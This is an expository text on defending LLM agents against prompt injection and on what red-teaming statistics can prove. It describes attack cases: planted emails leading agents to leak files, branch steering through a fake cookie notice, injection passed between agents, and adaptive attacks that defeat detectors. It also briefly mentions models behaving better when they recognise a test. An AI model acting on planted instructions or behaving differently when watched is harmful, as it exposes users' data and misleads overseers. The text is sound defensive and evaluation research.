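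Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, its designers must ensure that the text cannot trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably meet this requirement with current language models, so they ask which narrower agents can.

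Most of these designs treat the user as trusted and whatever the system reads on the user's behalf as untrusted. They help against indirect prompt injection but do little to stop users who want forbidden text themselves.

### Removing one power at a time

If an assistant can read its user's mail, see the user's private files and send messages, an attacker can steal a file by planting an email that tricks the assistant into sending it. The table shows what changes if the deployer removes one of these three abilities.

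| Power removed | Harm that becomes impossible | Harm that remains | Use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | An email giving the assistant hostile instructions | Hostile text in shared files | Inbox summaries and replies |
| Seeing private files | Theft of those files | Theft of other emails, false messages in the user's name | Answers and attachments drawn from the files |
| Sending messages | Emailing data out, sending false messages | Misleading summaries and drafts | Replies while the user is away |

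The third row is based on the assumption that data can leave only through messages. If the assistant's answers can contain links or images that the user's software loads automatically, data can also leave in their web addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention embedded links as one such channel. A deployer that wants to keep data in must therefore also block outgoing web requests or restrict them to approved addresses.

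Removing the system's ability to send messages is probably the least inconvenient restriction for most users, since they can still check a draft and send it themselves. But a firm that wants its assistant to answer customers overnight would lose its main reason for having one.

Meta proposed a similar test, the "Rule of Two", in 2025. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. The third property covers deleting a file as well as sending one, so the rule is broader than Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns data theft.

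To send the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, the system needed only two of the three properties, exposure to a stranger's email and the ability to send mail. The Rule of Two forbids that combination only if the deployer counts the user's mail account as a sensitive system, which the deployer probably should.

### Narrower permissions and human approval

A deployer can also keep all three powers but narrow them. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The assistant might read only one folder, for example, or write only to colleagues. David C passes on a simple version for language models, in which a model processing a stranger's text gets no more privileges than the stranger.

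What a task requires depends on how the agent chooses to do it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that has to write a report from some records. It can process the approved records on the user's own system, or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the task could do without it. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that satisfies

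permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions the user has granted

and ask for more only if it finds none. A deployer that simply grants whatever the agent's first plan calls for hasn't applied least privilege.

The deployer can ask the user to confirm actions that remain risky. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn of "confirmation fatigue" in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. These warnings are plausible, but they are not measurements of how often people approve without reading.

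Suppose an assistant asks its user for approval 30 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user will see about one malicious request a year, among thousands of harmless ones. Catching it by reading every request for ten seconds would take him five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year. Few people would keep this up, and if he approved the malicious request without reading it, the deployer that designed the system could hardly argue that he had agreed to the resulting theft.

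Asking users for approval less often may therefore protect them better. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several steps of the same decision, and interrupting the user mainly when the agent requests more access. The agent should explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The system also has to be held to what the user approved. In one scheme Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate program holds the passwords and carries out only the approved operation, so the agent can't show the user one message and send another.

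### Separating the plan from the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent more systematically. Each one forbids a particular route from untrusted text to an action.

| Design | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Actions outside a fixed list, and any feedback from their results to the model | Trigger the wrong action on the list, if he writes the request |
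| Plan then execute | Adding actions after the agent starts reading | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | Free text or tool calls from the models that each read one document | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Tools for the model that reads untrusted text, and untrusted text for the model with tools | Corrupt the reading model's answer |
| Code then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | Change the data that the program handles |
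| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's words in view when the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the system removes his words |

Context minimisation is the defence aimed at hostile users, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an example much like the Watsonville case. A customer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount on a car. The system turns his request into a database search for current offers, deletes his words, and writes the answer from the search results. A chatbot built this way probably wouldn't have repeated Chris Bakke's "legally binding offer", because the phrase would have been deleted before it answered.

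CaMeL is a leading example of the code-then-execute design. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager:

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, gets a summary and sends it to the manager.
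2. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an email that tells it to forward the whole mailbox can at worst make it return bad text.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the summary hidden from the planning model and records which data the summary came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy. The policy might, for instance, forbid sending private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

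The guarantee that comes from the first three steps is called control-flow integrity. If u is the user's request, d the tool descriptions and x the untrusted data, then

actions = run( plan(u, d), x )

The attacker controls the text x, but the planning model writes the whole plan before anything reads x. A planted email therefore can't add a tool call that isn't already in the plan, though it can still influence which of the plan's branches the system takes. A plan with three yes/no decisions and no loops allows at most 2³ = 8 sequences of actions.

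The email can also change the values the plan handles, which is why the fourth step matters. If the user had asked CaMeL to send the summary to "whoever runs the project", the plan would have taken the address from the emails, where an attacker could have put his own. The program would then have run as written and sent him the summary unless a policy stopped it.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that an ordinary plan for the task wouldn't contain, so separating the plan from the data should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, such as a payment.

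When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, even the easier 97 exposed an unexpected weakness. Asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the actions. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, on tasks shared among several agents. Averaged over five models, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1, against which attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Strong models can still benefit from CaMeL, because this test used standard attacks, and adaptive attacks beat every model in the public competitions.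 CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Applying the policies requires some way to classify each piece of data. Information-flow control, an older idea in computer security, attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs combine it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft apply this to agents in a system called FIDES, which uses one label for whether the data is trusted and another for who may read it.

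When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, a summary of both is only for

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

If either file is untrusted, so is the summary. Costa and colleagues then define two basic policies. The first forbids a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced the call. The second forbids sending data to anyone not permitted to read it. The second policy on its own doesn't stop an attacker from triggering a message, but it limits who can learn anything from that message.

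If applied strictly, the first policy would stop an agent from doing almost anything after opening an email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model and lets an isolated model answer narrow questions about it. If a user asks the agent to arrange any meeting requested in the latest emails, the isolated model can answer "yes" or "no" to whether they contain such a request, and then extract the details. An attacker can still get a false meeting into the calendar this way, but can't turn the answer "yes" into an instruction to forward a file.

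Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-word answer can still do great damage. If the question is whether somebody has approved a confidential draft for release, a false "yes" could send the whole draft out of the company. A policy therefore has to consider who has the authority to answer a question, as well as how long the answer may be.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the data from those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

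### The cost in useful work

Costa and colleagues measured how much such policies reduce agents' performance on AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking. The agents were built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
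|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none with them, excluding cases they think the benchmark misjudged. But the policies also kept the agent from completing most banking and chat tasks. FIDES recovered part of that loss in three settings. It did worse in travel, where the policies rarely interfered and the model struggled with the hidden data. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

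CaMeL shows a similar trade-off in other teams' tests. With policies on, it completed 37.5% of Garby and colleagues' banking runs, about half its rate without them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL let none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo through but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so a team with more experience of it might get better results. Without policies, CaMeL lowered scores on a benchmark of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest models. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

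AgentDojo may make designs that plan in advance look better than they are, because most of its tasks suit a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, the agent can tell beforehand that it must read the bill and send money. Many real tasks are less predictable. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that the correct steps depend on what the agent finds in about 20 tasks.

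Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain useful third-party instructions, such as a request to log in before checkout. A defence that ignores every outside instruction fails these tasks. CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely. Li and colleagues tested ten defences, and almost all of them either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

Agents that operate a screen are harder still to plan for, because the planning model can't look at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do if, say, a cookie notice appeared. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to what they call "branch steering". In one test,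 the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, because its plan included dealing with such notices. Policies help little here, because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site.

A deployer could reasonably accept a large loss of usefulness for an agent that moves money, and much less for one that sorts newsletters. How courts might weigh that loss against the expected harm is a question of liability. In engineering terms, the solution that sacrifices the least usefulness is often to build several narrow agents and give the dangerous powers only to those with predictable tasks.

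### Where a restricted system still fails

All of these designs can still show the user false text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. The agent performs only permitted actions, but the user misses whatever the other emails said. In the competition scenario where planted text hid a contract deadline, restrictions might have stopped the agent from marking the message as read, but the agent could still have left the message out of its summary. If the user then acts on a false summary, the harm comes from the user's own action, which no policy on tool calls will catch.

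Some tasks also require the agent to obey a document. A user may ask it to read a file and make the payment described there. If an attacker has replaced the file, the payment he wants looks exactly like the one the user asked for. Garby and colleagues' own system lets a plan declare a piece of untrusted data acceptable. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures were of this kind. CaMeL's designers had seen the same case in their evaluation and considered it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. A policy could block such payments, but then the agent couldn't do the task. Checking the payee against a list of known suppliers would be a better safeguard, though it wouldn't help with a new supplier.

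A wrong policy defeats the whole design, and a correct one can go wrong when the deployer puts it into practice. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. It then gives the agent a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid, and would deliver any document to anyone. To prevent this, the deployer has to make sure that

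effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy allows

Each component in the mail example worked as designed, but the system as a whole broke this condition. These mistakes are easy to make because widely used standards for connecting agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, define only coarse permissions. Limits on each agent can also fail to limit what the agents do in total. If a user authorises one purchase, and the agent hands the job to two others that may each buy one item, the user may end up with two items.

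Even with the right policy, the software that tracks the data can have gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in how CaMeL handles choices that depend on a secret. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and a program changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the variable alone, so the tracker never marks it as secret, even though anyone who sees "yes" can tell that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote a tracker with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of flaw. The proof holds only if the deployer labels the data correctly and puts checks on the dangerous tools.

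The guarantee can also disappear when one protected agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The applications database contained an attacker's instruction. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, both without changing their plans. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request, including the attacker's instruction, as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

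The fix was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and to keep the labels attached. None of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded after this change. The fix works when one deployer runs all the agents and can make them use the same protocol. If another company runs the third agent, the first deployer depends on that company's software to respect the labels, even if it has labeled its own data perfectly.

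## What red-teaming can and cannot prove

A deployer that has added filters and restricted its agents still has to find out whether attacks get through. If a tester can repeatedly get an AI office assistant to send a customer's file to a stranger, he has proved that anyone with his skill and budget can do the same. If he fails, he has only a null result, meaning that the test found no harmful output. A better tester might still succeed, or the same one might on his next attempt.

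A null result is evidence because it puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the attack can work under the conditions of the test.

### The rule of three

As with an attacker's repeated attempts, if each of n independent trials produces a harmful output with probability p, all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

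(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system produces no harmful outputs in n independent trials, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful outputs at about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, applies this rule to eight widely used test sets for language models. The largest has 2,100 items, and zero harmful outputs in that many independent trials leaves an upper bound of 0.14%, or about one in 700. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 1,400 harmful outputs, and an attacker who tried 500 times would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one. The true rate could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

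The 5% describes the test method rather than the system. If the true rate were above 0.14%, fewer than 5% of tests like this one would be clean. To lower the bound to one in a million, a deployer would need about three million clean trials.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur also asks how much a null result should influence somebody who is undecided between two harm rates, an elevated rate p and half that rate. The lower rate makes a clean run more likely. The ratio of the two chances is

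Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ

and multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts gives Λ = 0.07, so a person who started at even odds should now put the chance of the elevated rate at about 7%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only to about 44%. People therefore learn less from a clean result when the harm is rarer, and the rarest harms are often the ones they most want to exclude.

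A tester needs roughly 2 × ln(k) / p clean trials to cut the odds by a factor of k. The table gives Kaur's exact figures. Any number of clean trials gives an upper bound by the rule of three, but the stronger claims require a minimum number.

| Claim after a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate cut by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
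| A system with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far testing must lower the odds that a system is dangerous depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires testing to cut them a hundredfold. A test set the size of AdvBench can't do that, even at a harm rate of 1%.

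Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone can feasibly run. With that many trials, even a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, people should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

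With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally informative if the elevated harm rate is 0.13%. At 0.01%, one failure is about 26 times as informative as a clean result. At 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as informative as one failure.

A deployer could easily misuse that last figure to dismiss a working attack. In 520 prompts, a system with a harm rate of 1% should fail about five times, and one with half that rate should fail two or three times. A single failure is below both expected counts, so it still favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. But this comparison only concerns how often the system fails. If somebody can reproduce the failure, attackers can obtain the output whatever the average rate.

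The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but the harm rates are assumptions, since companies have published few estimates for leading models. "Acceptable" here means half the elevated rate, so a result that favours 0.5% over 1% still allows 5,000 harmful outputs per million requests. That might be tolerable if the outputs are rude poems, but hardly if they are instructions for making nerve agents. Some of the eight test sets don't try to elicit harm. The one with 2,100 items is a multiple-choice quiz, so it is useful here as an example of size, not as a test for deployers to copy.

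Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A deployer that uses a few hundred prompts to pick the safer of two models may be choosing largely at random.

### What counts as one trial

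The calculations so far assume independent trials, but authors of test sets often write many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later refusals add little. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 2,100 prompts are then worth about 620, and the upper bound rises from 0.14% to roughly 0.5%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

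A report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, shows how counting prompts instead of answers can obscure how often a model responds harmfully. According to Kaur, testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640 answers. They reported that four prompts produced at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which implies a rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. The report doesn't give the total number of harmful answers, though answers are what users receive. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were harmful.

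The unit matters even more when a person does the testing. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or at least without the notes from the first. Five failed campaigns of 100 messages are therefore five trials rather than 500. Solving the equation behind the rule of three for n = 5 gives

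p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

After five failed campaigns, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 45%.

A failed campaign is also uninformative if the testers couldn't have found the harm anyway. Laboratories that test blood for a virus check their method on a sample known to contain it. The equivalent for red-teaming, a positive control, is a model known to have the dangerous ability or weakness. Let q₁ be the share of campaigns that succeed when the system is dangerous, which the control estimates, and q₀ the share that succeed when the system is acceptable. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by

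(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a failure divides the odds by nine. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. A red team that advertises a 90% attack success rate has given only q₁, so its customers can't tell which case applies. q₀ could be high if, for example, the scoring rule counts harmless fiction as a success.

Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none publish how often testers find the known flaws in them. The false-positive rate is harder to estimate because testers would need a system they already know to be acceptable. A control would also be misleading if the model recognised the test and behaved better during it.

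The percentages in this example are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and the comparison considers only two possibilities. Five failed campaigns would favour a 10% success rate over a 90% one by 59,049 to one. That ratio overstates the evidence for safety, because a system that falls to 40% of campaigns would still survive five of them about 8% of the time.

### Prompts outside the test

All of these numbers apply only to prompts like those in the test. A chatbot might refuse every harmful request in English but answer most of them in another language. A test with a million English prompts would find no failures, even though the chatbot would answer most harmful requests from customers who write in the other language. A null result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use unless there is some reason to think that the test prompts represent real requests.

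Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real conversations. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real conversations. This is not very surprising, since ordinary users rarely ask for help making a bomb. The test prompts might still be close to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

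Small changes in a request's wording can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguard. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the open model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. A test that used only the original wording would have made Phi-4 seem much safer on this request than it was.

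A deployer's product can differ from the tested system in other ways. A bank that gives a well-tested model its own documents and a payment tool has built something that the model maker never tested. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise the field for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting how the model interacts with users and other software. They also argue that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

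### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can study a defence and change methods until one works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate was 96%, compared with the 2% originally reported.

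The table shows results for seven of these defences on tasks from AgentDojo, the standard test for agents. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack is an automated search that had up to 800 tries and learned from each failure.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
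| Spotlighting (special markers in the text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

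The GPT-5 Mini columns show why a control is necessary. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model even without a defence, so a vendor could have added any product and truthfully reported a success rate of zero. Some defences did help this model against the adaptive attack. Spotlighting, for instance, lowered its success rate from 75% to 47%, though it made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

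The successful searches were also fairly short, with a median of 13 to 110 tries before the first success, depending on the model and defence.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge, although few submissions worked. Against MELON, for instance, the success rate per submission ranged from 0.0%, presumably after rounding, to 2.4%. These averages, like those from the larger public competitions, mix experts with beginners. The results show that a defence can stop almost every attempt and still be beaten by someone.

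People and an automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A deployer that can afford only automated testing will therefore miss some attacks, but it won't necessarily miss more than if it had hired one person.

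These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and the search against detectors used the detector's confidence scores. They tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which set the plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore a reason to distrust claims based on fixed attacks, but they don't show that every kind of defence fails.

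In their view, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The value of that result depends on how hard the testers tried, so a deployer should ask about their time, budget and knowledge of the defence before asking about their success rate.

### From a small test to millions of requests

Companies can test thousands of prompts, but a popular product may receive millions of requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate what will happen at that scale from a test in which nothing went wrong.

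A prompt that got a refusal might have got a harmful answer on another try. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, calls the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. Most prompts in a test have tiny probabilities, but the largest ones show how close the system came to failing. As the number of prompts grows, the largest probability tends to grow in a regular way. If p(n) is the probability for the worst prompt in n, then

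−ln( −ln p(n) ) ≈ c + d × ln(n)

for constants c and d, which Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. The formula then predicts about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

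The team tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 and came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough for an early warning, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety guarantee. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

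Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that signaled the information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would have a probability above 50% of producing such an answer.

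The method relies on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. That condition fails when an attacker learns from refusals or a new group of customers arrives. The forecast also depends on only ten values, so a few unusual prompts can distort it. Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, so applying it to billions of requests means extrapolating beyond the range they checked. A deployer could use the forecast to decide when to look more closely, but not to promise that nothing will go wrong.

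Attackers can also send one request many times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* measured directly how often this succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reduces the testing needed by estimating success at a large number of attempts from a few attempts per request.

Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and measured the probability of harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

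Such large samples are expensive, so the team also used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make it less safe, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

estimate = average of [ P(answer | original) / P(answer | unsafe copy) ] × harmful

where "harmful" is 1 or 0. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate for the original is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. The team could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answer at all.

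This weakens Kaur's conclusion about rare harms, at least for people with access to a model's internals. Kaur says that a method needing far fewer samples as harm becomes rarer would move the boundary, and importance sampling appears to be such a method for a given prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, which searches for harmful answers and proves a lower bound on their total probability, even when that bound is extremely small. But neither method finds the prompts an attacker will use. Most deployers also rent their models and can't alter or inspect them, so they would need the model maker to run such tests.

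### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Red-teaming also requires judging whether each output is harmful, and in large tests another program usually does this. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judging program.

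The team then applied eight common judging methods to the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The reported attack success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method. One classifier rated the newer model safer, and another rated the older one safer. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for the older and 5.0% for the newer.

Some methods defined harm differently. The simplest searched for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two programs flagged for violence and two others treated as an obvious parody. Other disagreements came from mistakes. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Even with the same judge and the same scores from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores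 of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

One person wrote the human labels and couldn't verify every claim in the answers, so the labels aren't a perfect standard either. But the study kept the answers fixed, so the differences in the results must come from the scoring.

A judge that misses harmful outputs makes a null result weaker. If it catches a share s of them, the rule of three becomes

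p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered harmful, or 56%. If a classifier with that detection rate flags nothing in 2,100 trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.25%, instead of the 0.14% for a judge that misses nothing. OpenAI's tool caught 13 of the 48, which would raise the bound to about 0.53%.

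False alarms cause the opposite problem, especially in searches for rare outputs. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a test with 10,000 answers per request will record at least one false success for 63% of the requests that produced no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible, and some of the rare harms they counted may be false alarms.

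Attacks can make judging harder because they often produce garbled or unusual text that the judge's designers didn't expect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many automated judges performed close to random guessing under such conditions, and that their accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the answer. A deployer should therefore have people check a sample of its own system's answers, including some that the judge passed. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, partly because their automated attacker sometimes learned to get a high score without achieving anything harmful.

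The tester must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. If an attack works half the time and the tester tries it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.9%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the stricter count to measure how reliably an attack works. That may help researchers compare attacks, but a deployer protecting a stranger's medical file should count the first success, because a thief needs to steal the file only once.

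### What a deployer may truthfully claim

A deployer that describes a test precisely can usually say something useful about it. The statements in the table assume independent trials and a judge that catches every harmful output.

| Test and result | What the deployer may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| A tester stole a file and repeated the theft | An outsider with this skill and budget can steal such a file | That the flaw is negligible because other attempts failed |
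| 2,100 prompts from a named set, no harmful output | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.14% of such prompts produce harm | That the system doesn't produce harmful outputs |
| A fixed list of known attacks, none successful | The system withstood these attacks on this date | That it resists prompt injection |
| Five separate expert campaigns, none successful | With 95% confidence, a similar campaign has less than a 45% chance of success | That it withstood 500 independent attacks because each expert sent 100 messages |
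| A forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 | The expected worst case if future prompts resemble the test | That an attacker who adapts will do no better |

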